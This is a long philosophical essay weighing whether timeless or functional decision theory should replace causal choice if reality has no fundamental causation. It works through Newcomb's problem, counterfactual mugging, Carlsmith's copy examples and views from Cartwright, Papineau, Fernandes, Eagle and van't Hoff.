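Yudkowsky worries that the story is unstable. If everyone were a causal decision theorist, everyone would start chewing as soon as the statistics came out, and chewing would no longer indicate the gene. To keep the correlation, he imagines a population in which people without the gene reason evidentially and avoid gum, while carriers use a different computation and chew. Louie lives in this population and doesn't know whether he is a carrier.

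The graph now needs two logical nodes, one for each way of deciding. The gene determines which of them controls a person's behaviour. It has no arrow to either node, because a gene can affect which computation a brain runs but not what that computation outputs. The carriers' computation returns "chew", because if it returned "abstain", they would still be carriers and 99% of them would die instead of 89%.

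An evidential reasoner in Louie's position would think that if he avoided gum, he would probably lack the gene. Yudkowsky replies that this reasoner imagines Louie choosing differently while other people who run the same computation choose as before. If all of them avoided gum, the whole population would avoid it, and avoiding it would not be evidence about anyone's genes.

Yudkowsky describes a case that rules out the large sum of money in Newcomb's boxes as the only reason people answer that problem differently from the gum problem. Researchers give each volunteer one of two sodas at random. One produces an unconscious craving for chocolate ice cream and the other for vanilla. Anyone who drank the chocolate soda will receive $1,000,000, and anyone who eats vanilla ice cream will receive $1,000. Of the people who picked each flavour in the past, 90% had drunk the matching soda.

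| | Expected payoff for EDT | Expected payoff for TDT |
|---|---|---|
| One box, predictor right 90% of the time | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| Two boxes, same predictor | $101,000 | $101,000 |
| Chocolate ice cream | $900,000 | $500,000 |
| Vanilla ice cream | $101,000 | $501,000 |

For an EDT agent, the two problems are numerically identical. A TDT agent takes one box but eats vanilla, because the soda contains no model of how the agent decides. Yudkowsky tried both problems on four friends who had not heard of Newcomb's problem. Three took one box, and all four chose vanilla. Four people are too few to show how common these choices are, but their answers show that some people find TDT's combination of choices natural before they know any theory that recommends it.

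### What the theory takes as given

The soda and the prediction match the agent's choice equally often. A TDT agent treats them differently only because it draws an arrow from its logical node to the prediction and none to the soda. The agent must know where the arrows go before it can apply the procedure, and the procedure includes no method for finding out.

Some of this knowledge is ordinary causal knowledge. The agent has to know that the soda produces the craving, that the copy's choice determines what goes into the box, and that gum protects the throat. Yudkowsky notes that TDT would count as a causal decision theory under some people's definition, which includes any theory that uses causal language. He adds that TDT could be stated in purely counterfactual terms, but he uses causal graphs throughout and writes that separating decision theory from causal networks is beyond the ambition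 of his essay. Someone who recommends TDT because reality has no causes would have to separate the two, or show that causal graphs remain useful when nothing fundamental corresponds to their arrows.

The agent also has to know which systems share its computation. This is easy for exact copies, but Yudkowsky's theory also has to handle much looser cases. In the gum example, Mary asks whether Mary should chew and Norman asks whether Norman should. Their questions have different inputs, so by Yudkowsky's distinction they are different computations that use the same algorithm. He nevertheless treats them as one because, he argues, they match at the appropriate level of abstraction. That is plausible for Mary and Norman, but he gives no general rule for finding the appropriate level. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between two people who merely think alike, the choice of level could determine whether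 they cooperate.

Finally, the agent needs initial probabilities for the outputs of computations it hasn't finished. Yudkowsky sets this problem aside and says that, for the moment, asking a human mathematician will do.

### From timeless to functional decision theory

In 2017, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT), which keeps TDT's central idea. An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and chooses the output that would lead to the best outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between this function and the physical systems that compute it "subjunctive dependence". A predictor can depend on the agent's function without being built like the agent, just as two calculators of quite different design both show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048. FDT agrees with TDT in all the cases above.

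The theories differ over what an agent should do with its observations. A TDT agent first updates, revising its probabilities based on what it has seen, and only then compares the possible outputs. This costs it money in counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin and asks you for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts you would have paid on tails.

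Before the toss, a policy of paying on tails has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. A TDT agent that has seen tails gives heads a probability of zero, so paying looks like a $100 loss and it refuses. The predictor would have foreseen this and paid it nothing on heads. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) avoids the problem by judging policies by their expected value before the toss.

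FDT leaves open whether an agent should update. The February 2025 revision of LessWrong's entry on TDT describes FDT as a successor to TDT for this reason and calls updating TDT's "fundamental mistake". It describes UDT as clearly superior in cases like counterfactual mugging, but calls TDT a substantial step towards a theory that always recommends the winning choice. If updating is a mistake, FDT allows agents to avoid it but doesn't require them to, so an FDT agent that updates on seeing tails will also keep its $100.

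The entry also reports that Yudkowsky and Soares hoped FDT would cover both TDT and UDT, and invited Dai to co-author the FDT paper. He declined because he meant UDT to be close in spirit to EDT, while the paper had adopted many of the intuitions behind CDT. It replaced physical causation with a kind of logical causation, in which mathematical facts influence physical events. FDT, the official successor to TDT, is therefore still a theory about what a decision brings about, which makes it an odd choice for someone who rejects CDT because they believe nothing causes anything.

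## The case for timeless decision theory as the default

The LessWrong commenter stated the claim in two sentences and never laid out the reasoning in order. With help from the rest of the thread, it becomes an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. Reality contains no basic causal relation.
2. If it contains none, CDT has no special warrant for counting only what an act causes.
3. Dependence through a shared computation exists whether or not causation does.
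4. A capable agent takes into account every world that contains its computation.
5. Therefore a capable agent should use TDT for all its choices, and not only when somebody is predicting it.

"Default" here means the theory an agent ought to use.

Russell's argument supports the opening premise, at least for fundamental physics. People who believe in emergent causation will object to the next step, so the case is most persuasive to eliminativists about causation.

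### Fixed facts

People who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem often argue that nothing they do now will change whether the million is there. Yudkowsky replies that in a deterministic world the future is just as fixed. The laws and the state of the world a century ago already determine what you will eat tomorrow. If you should ignore whether the million is there because it is fixed, then you also have no reason to plan tomorrow's dinner.

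He therefore distinguishes changing a thing from determining it. To change something is to make it different from how it was. Painting a white door red changes the door. It also determines the colour the door will have at noon tomorrow, but doesn't change that colour, which was always going to be red. On this view nobody changes the future, and an agent that takes one box can determine an earlier forecast without changing the past.

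Yudkowsky also discusses a version of Newcomb's problem from the mathematics writer Martin Gardner, in which both boxes are transparent. One holds $1,000 and the other holds a sheet of paper with a large whole number on it. If the number is prime, whoever takes the sheet gets $1,000,000. The predictor wrote down a prime if it expected you to take only the sheet, and a composite number if it expected you to take both boxes. You may not check whether the number is prime until you have chosen.

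People who take only the sheet will nearly always find that their number is prime, while people who take both boxes will nearly always leave with $1,000. This is so even though whether a number is prime has nothing to do with the person choosing and was settled before people existed. That seems an even better reason to take both boxes than the money already being in place.

Suppose the predictor never makes a mistake. If you haven't read the digits, you can say that the predictor would have written a different number had you been going to choose differently, and arithmetic stays the same. This is harder to say once you have read them, because you now have to consider both taking the sheet with this number being prime and taking both boxes with the same number being composite. One of these is mathematically impossible. TDT already needs alternatives of this kind, which *Ingredients of Timeless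 Decision Theory* calls "(impossible) possible worlds".

Gardner's problem suits the LessWrong claim well, because a number's primality has no date and no causes. In a world without causation, an agent would be in a similar position with everything it cared about. If it dismissed the number because it has no causal effect on it, it would have to dismiss everything else for the same reason, including whether it eats.

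But a fixed future does little by itself to undermine CDT. *Decision and foreknowledge* assumes that the future is as fixed as the past and still sets out causal decision theory. This is consistent, because CDT requires only that acts cause some things and not others. Yudkowsky has answered a popular argument for taking both boxes, but a causal theorist can give up that argument and keep the theory. An argument against the theory itself also needs the premise that there are no causes. A CDT agent that accepted both that the future is fixed and that there are no causes would need some other reason to treat tomorrow's dinner differently from yesterday's forecast.

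### A diagram with nobody outside it

CDT's interventions raise a related difficulty. In a trial of chewing gum, the researcher who hands out the gum is outside the causal graph of gene, gum and abscess. Her instructions override whatever would otherwise have led people to chew, so it makes sense to cut the arrows into the gum variable.

If the graph is extended to cover the whole universe, it includes the researcher and everything that led to her instructions, so nobody is outside it to set a variable by hand. Yudkowsky points out that an agent making a choice is always in this position, because its brain is part of the world it is trying to model. When a CDT agent cuts the arrow from its disposition to its act, it imagines an act that has no cause.

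A TDT agent doesn't have to imagine a break in the physical chain of events, as a CDT agent does. No arrows lead into its logical node, so it can suppose a different output and leave every physical link in place, including the links between its own body and its past. The drawback is that a different output would contradict mathematics, so a TDT agent has to consider impossible worlds, while the acts a CDT agent considers involve no contradiction.

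This isn't obviously a good trade. No one can set the result of a computation from outside arithmetic, just as no one can set a variable from outside the universe. Yudkowsky can answer that the agent is only reasoning about a result it doesn't yet know, not setting it. But a CDT agent can say much the same about its severed arrow, which it uses to compare options, not to describe anything that happens. The whole-universe diagram gives us a reason to doubt that interventions are part of basic reality, which eliminativists already doubted.

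### Does a shared computation survive?

Logical relations look safer to assume than causal ones. In his essay *Causal Universes*, Yudkowsky considers a world in which people can travel back in time. He argues that such a world could have a straightforward logical description even if it had no causal one. In a simpler universe, such as the Game of Life (a grid of cells that live or die according to their neighbours at the previous step), we can calculate each moment from the one before. We can't do that if an earlier moment also depends on a later one, but we can still state the conditions that the whole history has to satisfy.

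An eliminativist still has to explain what it means for a physical object to run a computation. A calculator multiplies 678 by 987, but a poster with the right answer printed on it does not. The natural explanation is causal. Pressing the calculator's keys puts its circuits into states that cause further states, and the last of these lights up the screen. Without causation, we need another way to distinguish the calculator from the poster.

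Laws might be enough to distinguish the calculator from the poster without causation. Under the laws the calculator obeys, other keys would go with other digits on the screen, while the poster would show 669,186 whatever anyone pressed. This answer seems reasonable, but it relies on claims about what would have happened if someone had pressed different keys. Computation therefore survives the loss of causation only if some counterfactuals survive too, and if there are counterfactuals about keys and screens, there may also be some about an agent's own acts.

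### Control without causation

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that such dependence, if it exists, is relevant to choice, and that people can "control" things they cannot cause.

In his main example, you are a deterministic computer program that wants money only for itself. The authorities copy you, put the copy so far away that no signal from you could reach it before it chooses, and give you both identical inputs. Each of you can either send the other $1,000,000 or keep $1,000.

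Each room also has a whiteboard. If you want a particular sentence to appear on your copy's board, you only have to write it on yours. If someone offers you ten million dollars to make the two boards differ, you will fail, however clever or unpredictable you try to be, because your copy will have the same idea at the same moment. The only possible results are that you both send the million or you both keep the thousand.

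Suppose you are a CDT agent and think it 99% likely that your copy will keep its thousand. You calculate:

- Send: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000
- Keep: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

You therefore keep the $1,000. Carlsmith objects that if you send the million, you should expect $1,000,000, not $10,000, because you know that your copy will do the same. Changing the 99% doesn't help, because CDT uses the same probability for both acts, while you know that the copy's choice will match yours whichever you choose.

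Carlsmith extends the point to the past. Suppose the authorities made the copy on Monday and you choose on Friday. Your state on Monday and the program's rules already settled what you would choose. After choosing, you could find another copy that nobody had touched since Monday, run it on the same inputs, and watch it do what you did. Carlsmith thinks you decided what Monday's program would turn out to produce, much as people in a deterministic world decide what their future will turn out to be. He doesn't think you changed anything about Monday, just as replacing the milk in your fridge with juice doesn't change the fact that you had milk on Monday.

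For Newcomb's problem, he imagines practising with play money. You try reaching for one box and grabbing the other at the last moment, or choosing by the number of letters in a sentence you have just made up, but the predictor is right every time. After enough rounds, you would feel that you could decide what the opaque box contained, and it would be strange to forget this when the money became real.

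Carlsmith concedes that the intuition is strongest when the correlation holds whatever you do and for whatever reason. Two people with slightly different minds might make the same choice when a million dollars is at stake but behave quite differently when they are playing around. He still thinks they should cooperate when the stakes are real, if their choices are correlated closely enough. But neither would feel they were moving the other's arm, and the argument depends more on how strong the correlation is.

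*Notes on "Can you control the past"*, a set of comments addressed to Carlsmith, attributes much of the apparent magic to a faulty framing. The case does sound less magical if we describe the twins as we would two calculators. Nothing travels between their whiteboards, and both show the result of the same computation. But on this description, your copy controls you exactly as much as you control it. A causal theorist can accept everything Carlsmith says about the whiteboards and still deny that such a symmetrical relation gives you a reason to act.

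The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises a related objection to FDT, TDT's successor. He thinks an agent should consider what would happen if it chose each act. An FDT agent instead considers what would happen if FDT recommended each act, which is a supposition about everyone who follows the theory.

Schwarz's example is a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. You see $1,000 in one and $1,000,000 in the other, so taking both would give you $1,001,000. To reject that option, you have to imagine that the theory had always recommended it. The predictor would then have expected you to take both boxes, and the million would not be there. Schwarz can fairly say that you are choosing which boxes to take, not what the theory recommends.

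The same objection applies to TDT, which also evaluates the output of a computation that may run in many places. The objection is weakest for Carlsmith's twins, because you and your copy are identical programs with identical inputs, so you can't send the money while your copy keeps its own. It is stronger when a predictor knows only which theory you follow, because what you do on this occasion could then differ from the theory's advice.

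I find nothing in Carlsmith's case, though, that requires a world without causation.

The twins live in a world of ordinary markers and cables, and the authorities copied them by ordinary means. If the argument works, CDT is wrong even where causation is fully real, so the premise that reality is non-causal is unnecessary. Carlsmith also doesn't conclude in favor of TDT. He rejects CDT, weakly favors EDT over it, and is interested in theories on which agents should follow the policy they would have wanted to commit to.

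### Many worlds

The LessWrong commenter also suggested that TDT is essentially what you get when a CDT agent thinks about multiple possible worlds, and that a superintelligence would surely do so. Their example was the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible result of a quantum event occurs in its own branch of reality. The other commenter replied that these branches are different from the possible worlds that TDT compares. The first answered that branches are one kind of possible world, though not the only kind.

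A CDT agent can believe in quantum branches without changing how it chooses. It weights the branches that would follow from each act as it would otherwise weight possible outcomes, then adds up the weighted values. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has already acted in every branch that contains the boxes, so the agent takes both.

The two commenters were partly talking about different things, because a "world" can mean two things in TDT. It can be a place where the computation runs. If the same deterministic program receives the same inputs in a thousand branches, a TDT agent can draw an arrow from its logical node to each branch. A world can also be one of the alternatives the agent compares, such as the one in which its computation returns "two boxes". At most one of these alternatives is possible. The thousand branches all exist, and they can't supply the alternatives because the program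 does the same thing in every branch.

Elsewhere in the thread, the commenter made a better attempt at getting from CDT to one-boxing. If the predictor works by simulating you, you can't be sure whether you are the original or the simulation, so you should choose as though you might be the simulation. Carlsmith works through this idea. Suppose you think each is 50% likely, and that you want the original to have as much money as possible whichever you are. If you are the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to add $1,000,000. If you are the original, it costs $1,000. On average, taking one box is better by:

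0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

A CDT agent would therefore take one box, but only because its simulation cares about money that goes to someone else. If the agent wants money only for itself, and the predictor will delete the simulation as soon as it has chosen, the simulation gains nothing from either choice. Taking one box then loses $500 in expectation, so the CDT agent takes both. Similarly, selfish CDT twins who don't know which of them is the copy will each keep the thousand, since that pays more whichever they are. A TDT agent would send the million, so being unsure where it is doesn't always make a CDT agent choose as a TDT agent would.

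An agent's goals also affect how much the premise about many worlds matters. The commenter thought a superintelligence might want to exist in as large a share of the possible worlds as it could, and conceded that TDT's advantage depended on roughly this kind of goal. An agent that cares about only one world can know about the others and still give them no weight, except where they affect its own.

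If an agent should consider every world that contains its computation, TDT is the wrong theory for it. In counterfactual mugging, a TDT agent that has seen the coin land tails stops considering the world in which it landed heads, even though the predictor in that world is modelling its choice. A UDT agent considers both worlds. Wei Dai proposed Tegmark's collection of all mathematical structures as the default setting for a general decision theory, arguing that we can't rule out that they all exist, and might care about them even if they don't. This is close to the LessWrong commenter's idea, but it supports UDT rather than TDT. A defender of TDT could restrict the premise to worlds that fit what the agent has observed, but the argument would then rely much less on a larger reality.

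### What would replace causation

A world without time may not favour timeless decision theory, despite the name. Another LessWrong commenter thought it very unlikely that TDT or UDT depended on denying the reality of time, though they admitted to not having worked out the details of either. They pointed out that even Barbour's timeless picture leaves room for histories. Quantum mechanics assigns each arrangement of the universe a number with a phase, which is like the position of a hand on a clock face. One can trace a path from arrangement to arrangement by following the direction in which the phase increases fastest, and call that path a history.

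Yudkowsky connected timeless physics and TDT in his own work. *Timeless Physics* first gives an argument that he credits, more or less, to Barbour. If everything in the universe slowed down together, every clock would slow too and nobody could detect it, so we should ask whether a "global rate of motion" means anything. The essay then gives a second argument of his own, which he recalls thinking of while developing his decision theory. This explains why the ideas arrived together, but someone could take either one box or both in Newcomb's problem whether or not they believe time is real. If TDT doesn't need a timeless world, we can't infer TDT from a timeless world without some further premise.

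The same gap appears when we remove causation. Two-way laws of the kind Russell described still leave many dependencies, most of which have nothing to do with computation. Gary Drescher gives the example of someone who raises a hand because they want the universe to have been, a billion years ago, in a state that would lead to their raising it. Under deterministic laws, raising the hand guarantees that the universe was in such a state. Nothing was running the person's computation a billion years ago, so the simplest TDT graph has no arrow from their decision to that state. Someone who has stopped believing in causes needs a reason to take into account the link between their decision and a predictor's prediction but ignore this one.

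TDT's own examples become harder to defend without causal direction. In the ice cream problem, the soda produces a craving that influences the choice, so choosing differently would not change the soda, and a TDT agent eats vanilla. If there were no fact about what causes what, and the agent knew only that soda and flavour match 90% of the time, it would have no basis for holding the soda fixed. If it went by the correlation, it would choose chocolate, as an EDT agent would.

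Neither the soda nor the million dollars runs the agent's computation, so a defender of TDT can't use that fact to distinguish the two cases. The agent's decision is logically linked to the forecast, but TDT also needs the contents of the box to depend physically on the forecast. If that physical dependence can exist without basic causation, an agent may be able to use the same kind of dependence to make CDT's calculations. If it can't, neither theory can give its answer to Newcomb's problem.

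The argument therefore depends less on the non-causal premise than its wording suggests. It depends mostly on two other ideas, that shared computation is itself a reason for choice and that an agent should count all the worlds in which its computation occurs. Carlsmith's twins example gives considerable support to the first idea, though the example is set in a world with causes. The second idea depends on what the agent cares about, and its strongest form favours UDT.

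## The case for causal or counterfactual choice without fundamental causation

Even if physics contains no causes, people have to decide whether to take an aspirin for a headache, and some of their decisions are better than others. Cartwright (1979) argued in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies* that nobody can tell effective strategies from ineffective ones without causal laws. If she is right, anyone who wants to act sensibly still needs causes.

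Her main example is a letter from TIAA, a company that insured college teachers. The company told her that its policyholders live longer on average than customers of ordinary insurers, but that it "simply wouldn't be true" that buying a policy would lengthen her life. Cartwright thinks claims like this are objectively true or false. French canal builders in Central America found that spraying oil on swamps stopped malaria from spreading, while burying contaminated blankets did nothing. Neither result depended on what they believed about malaria or how much they wanted to be rid of it.

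Correlations can even point the wrong way, as van’t Hoff (2022), in *In defense of causal eliminativism*, illustrates with an invented case. The table gives people's chances of living to 85:

| | No asthma | Asthma | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a life insurance policy | 90% | 50% | 58% |
| Has no policy | 85% | 40% | 76% |

The policy improves the chances of people with asthma and of people without it. But policyholders as a whole do much worse, because four in five of them have asthma, compared with one in five of everyone else:

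- Policy: 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%
- No policy: 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 40% = 76%

Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Yudkowsky's gum case has the same structure.

Cartwright's remedy is to divide people into groups that are alike in every other cause of the outcome, see what the strategy does in each group, and average the results according to how common the groups are. Let S be the strategy, G the goal and K a full description of the other causes. The strategy is effective if:

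Σ P(G | S & K) × P(K) > Σ P(G | K) × P(K)

If half the population has asthma, this way of averaging gives a 70% chance of reaching 85 with a policy and 62.5% without one, so buying the policy is sensible.

The formula contains only probabilities, but we need to know some causes before we can choose the right groups to apply it to. Berkeley's graduate school was once accused of discrimination because it rejected a higher proportion of women than of men. When statisticians looked at its 85 departments separately, women did about as well as men in most of them, and sometimes better. Women had tended to apply to the departments that rejected the most applicants. This seemed to clear the university. Cartwright points out that it would not have done so if the difference had disappeared only when the statisticians sorted applicants by how well they could roller-skate, because applying to an oversubscribed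 department causes rejection and, as far as anyone knows, roller-skating doesn't.

Cartwright's examples are a strong argument against replacing causes with bare correlations. She concludes that causal laws are irreducible, but the examples require only facts about what causes what among swamps, insurance policies and university departments, and those facts could depend on something more basic.

### Causes at the scale of agents

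Agents are large objects that choose between large-scale acts, such as opening an umbrella or leaving it shut, to get large-scale results, such as staying dry. Experimenters intervene at the same scale. An agent therefore needs causal facts about umbrellas and rain, but may not need any about electrons.

Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, proposes a source for such facts. Suppose that weight and anxiety vary independently and that both affect blood pressure:

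blood pressure = a × weight + b × anxiety + e

Here a and b are fixed numbers, and e stands for everything else that affects blood pressure, down to microscopic details. Algebra alone gives this equation no direction, since we could rearrange it so that weight and anxiety each depend on blood pressure. But e would then appear in the leftover terms of all the equations, so those terms would no longer be statistically independent of one another. Papineau takes the real causal order to be the one that keeps them independent. So the direction comes from laws and statistics, both of which can be stated without referring to causes.

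Papineau has reason to think that these structures are common, because physicists use very similar ones to explain one-way processes such as the spreading of a gas. The structures appear only in coarse descriptions of a system, so we should expect to lose sight of causes when we describe everything in terms of fundamental physics. Some contrived sets of equations pass his test but run against the true causal order. He excludes them with further conditions, which he only sketches in the paper.

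His account also explains how general causal claims can guide a particular choice. Once Jane Doe has allowed for other causes, she can use the claim that smoking causes cancer to judge how likely smoking is to make the difference in her own case, though not whether it would. In van't Hoff's example, the policy makes the difference for 5% of people without asthma and 10% of people with it. If half the population has asthma, someone who doesn't know whether they have it can put the chance that the policy will make the difference for them at 7.5%. Papineau thinks agents can reason in much the same way if the laws are not deterministic. The figure would then measure how much the act changes the chance of the result.

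In Newcomb's problem, an agent who follows Papineau's method holds its own disposition fixed and takes both boxes, as a CDT agent does.

Papineau accepts that plain correlations are good for predicting what will happen after an act. He thinks they are bad guides to choice because a rational choice must causally affect whether the agent gets what it wants. People who take one box in Newcomb's problem deny this. If causation is emergent, there are still facts about what an agent's acts cause, but it doesn't follow that the agent should consider only those facts.

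### Deliberation and useful fictions

In *A Deliberative Approach to Causation* (2017), Fernandes complains that the leading accounts of causation don't explain why agents should care about the relations those accounts describe. She starts from decisions instead, and holds that A causes B if and only if an agent's decision to do A for the sake of B, reached by "proper deliberation", would be good evidence of B. If Tamsin's decision to take an umbrella in order to stay dry is good evidence that she will stay dry, then taking it is a cause of her staying dry. Nobody actually has to deliberate about A, because the condition concerns what a decision would be evidence for.

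Deliberation is proper only if it meets two conditions. The agent's decision must be good evidence that she will act on it, and her other evidence must leave open both what she will decide and whether the outcome she is aiming for will happen. Suppose Tamsin always takes her umbrella when she sees rain. Her decision to take it is good evidence of rain, but she has already seen the rain, so she can't properly deliberate about taking the umbrella in order to make it rain.

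In her doctoral thesis, *A Deliberative Account of Causation*, Fernandes (2016) argues more generally that causes come before their effects because deliberation undermines the evidence that decisions give about the past. The gum case suggests how this might work, since avoiding gum would stop being evidence about people's genes if they avoided it for the sake of that evidence.

But Newcomb's predictor remains reliable about people who take one box to get the million. Their decision is still excellent evidence that the money is there, and nothing else they know settles whether it is. Taken at face value, Fernandes's condition makes taking one box a cause of the million being in the box, although somebody put it there earlier. Fernandes allows some exceptions to her condition, and this could be one. If it isn't, an agent could accept her account, choose by what its acts cause, and still take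 one box.

Eagle suggests that we should accept a causal model if it gets the physical facts right and helps us to choose, without believing that the world contains the additional causal structure it describes. Bas van Fraassen similarly argued that scientists can use a theory about unobservable things while believing only what it implies about observable ones.

He gives an example of how much difference such a model can make. Someone who has just missed the main deadline for graduate school can apply for mid-year entry or wait for the next main round. The invented figures show how many past applicants got in:

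| | English | Spanish | Both departments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-year entry | 0 of 15 | 5 of 25 | 5 of 40 |
| Main round | 6 of 135 | 10 of 25 | 16 of 160 |

The applicant values mid-year admission at 49, admission in the main round at 45, mid-year rejection at 1 and later rejection at 0. An EDT agent who used only the combined figures would value applying now at 7 and waiting at 4.5. If the applicant instead assumes that the department is a background cause and holds it fixed, the values are 3.4 and 6, so waiting is better. Eagle thinks the applicant has to make this assumption to deliberate, but that it doesn't have to be true.

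Eagle requires a causal model that guides choice to fit observed frequencies and experimental results, even if the model is a fiction. He also requires that agents who rely on it not fare systematically worse over the long run than they would with another available model.

This last requirement is awkward for people who take both boxes. Over a long series of Newcomb problems, an agent would do far better with a model in which its choice determines what is in the box. Eagle could object that this model fails in experiments, since physically making the agent take one box or both at the last moment would not change the contents. But in a TDT agent's model, the arrow to the forecast starts at the agent's computation, not at the movement of its hand. The model therefore predicts the experiment correctly, and the agent also earns more money by using it. Eagle's standard may favour TDT, even though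 he introduced it to explain why we should keep using causal models.

### Choosing with no causes at all

Van't Hoff defends eliminativism itself. She starts with the difficulty Cartwright's argument creates for it. Eliminativists believe that every causal claim is false, so they should give each one a probability of zero. If they had to use those probabilities to evaluate their acts, every act would have a value of zero, and they would have no reason to open an umbrella in the rain.

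Van't Hoff replies that decision theory never needed causes. Suppose you want a golf ball to leave its tee. If you swing, you will hit it and knock Ada's club out of the way. If you don't, Ada will hit it. Your swing would cause the ball to move, and standing still would not. But the ball will move in either case, so you have no reason to swing unless you care about being the one who hits it. An agent who counted only what it caused would still prefer to swing, while one who compared what would happen if it swung with what would happen if it didn't would be indifferent.

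She therefore proposes counterfactual decision theory (CFDT):

Val(A) = Σ Cr(A > S) × V(A & S)

Cr(A > S) is how confident the agent is that S would be true if it did A, and V(A & S) is the value of doing A in state S. The formula has the same form as Gibbard and Harper's for CDT, but van't Hoff can't interpret it the same way.

Causal theorists exclude backtracking counterfactuals, such as "If I bought a policy, I would probably have asthma", by saying that the formula concerns causal dependence. Allowing this one would bring back the misleading figure of 58%. An eliminativist has to exclude such counterfactuals for some other reason.

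### Why the counterfactuals run forward

Van't Hoff takes her reason from the philosophers David Albert and Barry Loewer, who developed it from the physics of heat. If the gas in a closed box has half spread out, physicists can combine the laws of motion with a standard probability distribution over the molecules' positions and velocities to calculate that the gas will very probably be more spread out later. But the same calculation run backwards implies that it was also more spread out earlier, which is wrong. To get the past right, physicists assume that things began in a state of very low entropy. For the universe as a whole, this assumption is called the Past Hypothesis.

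Loewer applies the same method to decisions. Let M be the large-scale state of the world at the moment of choice, including where the furniture is but not where each molecule is. A decision is a small event in the agent's brain, and different decisions are compatible with the same M. The chance that B would happen if the agent decided on A is:

P(B | A & M & the laws & the Past Hypothesis)

Small differences in a brain can soon lead to large differences in the world, as when a person reaches for one box instead of two, but they make no such difference to the large-scale past. This is because M includes footprints, photographs and other traces, which nearly determine what happened if the universe began in an orderly state. Decisions therefore affect the probabilities of later large-scale events but not earlier ones, and we can explain why without mentioning causes.

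Van’t Hoff has to adjust this method because it uses conditional probabilities. David Lewis proved that the probability of a conditional can't always equal the corresponding conditional probability. She therefore uses a technique called imaging. Suppose an agent assigns these probabilities before choosing in Newcomb's problem:

| | Box full | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | 48% | 2% |
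| Agent takes two boxes | 2% | 48% |

We find the ordinary conditional probability by discarding the lower row and scaling up the upper row, which gives a 96% chance that the box is full if the agent takes one box. With imaging, we instead move the probability of each case in the lower row to the most similar case in which the agent takes one box. If the most similar case is the one with the same box contents, the 2% moves up the left-hand column and the 48% moves up the right-hand column, so the chance that the box is full is 50%.

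At the moment of choice, the money is already in the opaque box or it isn't. Its contents are part of M, so a CFDT agent holds them fixed. Suppose that the agent is 99% sure that the box is empty:

- One box: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $0 = $10,000
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The agent takes both boxes. It doesn't need to know any physics to do this, because the entropy account only explains why it should use forward-looking counterfactuals, which most people use anyway. Van’t Hoff concedes that her method leaves little room for deliberating about the past, as a time traveller might.

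Her result undermines the argument from a non-causal reality to TDT. That argument assumes that the way CDT agents choose has no special warrant without basic causation. But someone who denies that any causation exists can make the same calculation as a CDT agent and take the same boxes.

### Causation under another name

Van't Hoff may have kept causation and merely stopped using the word. One of her replies to this objection uses an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. An enemy commander orders a pilot to intercept Suzy's bomber, Billy shoots the pilot down, and Suzy bombs her target. Without the order, Billy would not have shot, and without his shot, Suzy would have failed. If this kind of dependence were causation, and a cause of a cause were always a cause, the enemy's order would have caused the bombing. That is absurd, because Suzy would have succeeded if nobody had given the order.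 The argument works only if a cause of a cause is always a cause, which is disputed.

Van't Hoff also has an argument that doesn't need chains, based on Field's example of the hose and the prayer. Dependence is too widespread to be causation if whether the fire goes out depends on everything in its past light cone. She argues that such dependence can still guide action because it comes in degrees. An eliminativist can prefer a hose to a prayer because whether the fire goes out depends far more strongly on the hose.

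Some philosophers would say that whatever guides successful action counts as causation. Van't Hoff disagrees, because she thinks our concept of a cause includes requirements that nothing in the world meets. CDT and CFDT agents both take two boxes, so this dispute doesn't affect the choice. A CDT agent can use causation if it is emergent, as the other philosophers' view implies, and a CFDT agent can do without it if van't Hoff is right.

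Eagle objects on different grounds that van't Hoff has to add to fundamental physics, just as believers in causal models do. She relies on a division of the world into large-scale states, a probability distribution over small-scale ones, and a measure of similarity between possible worlds, none of which comes from the dynamical laws. This is a fair objection to anyone who wants to recover effective strategies from the laws alone. But an eliminativist only needs to avoid adding causes, and physicists already use large-scale states and probability distributions to explain why gases spread.

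The philosopher Andy Egan devised a harder case. Paul can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he would much rather live with them than die. He thinks he probably isn't a psychopath, but he also believes that only a psychopath would press the button. Van’t Hoff gives these values:

| | Paul is a psychopath | Paul is not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
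| Press | −50 | 10 |
| Don't press | −24 | −44 |

If Paul thinks there is a 10% chance that he is a psychopath, a CFDT calculation gives pressing a value of 4 and not pressing a value of −42. Under CFDT, he can't reason that if he pressed, he would have to be a psychopath. Most people think he shouldn't press. Dorothy Edgington proposes that he instead ask how likely it is, given that he presses, that pressing will cause his death. Her proposal gives the popular answer, but an eliminativist can't use it because it requires beliefs about causes.

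Van't Hoff borrows a reply from the philosopher James Joyce. As Paul becomes inclined to press, he gains evidence that he is a psychopath, and he should take that evidence into account before he acts. With these values, he stops preferring to press once he is 67.5% confident that he is a psychopath. At that point both options are worth −30.5, so he may do either.

This still doesn't explain why pressing seems wrong. Van't Hoff adds that people may have more than one idea of an effective strategy, and that she only has to account for one of them. CDT in its usual form has the same trouble with Paul, so his case doesn't show that CFDT is a worse theory, though a more thoroughly causal theory might avoid the weakness they share.

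### Why aren't you rich?

A defender of TDT can accept everything Albert and Loewer say about entropy and still object to how van't Hoff uses it. To imagine choosing differently, an agent has to decide what to keep the same. Loewer keeps the large-scale present the same and changes only the agent's brain. Fernandes asks why we should assume that a change in the brain would not come with changes in the surroundings. She isn't arguing for TDT, but in Newcomb's problem the brain and the surroundings do vary together, since people whose brains are about to settle on one box are nearly always standing in front of a full one.

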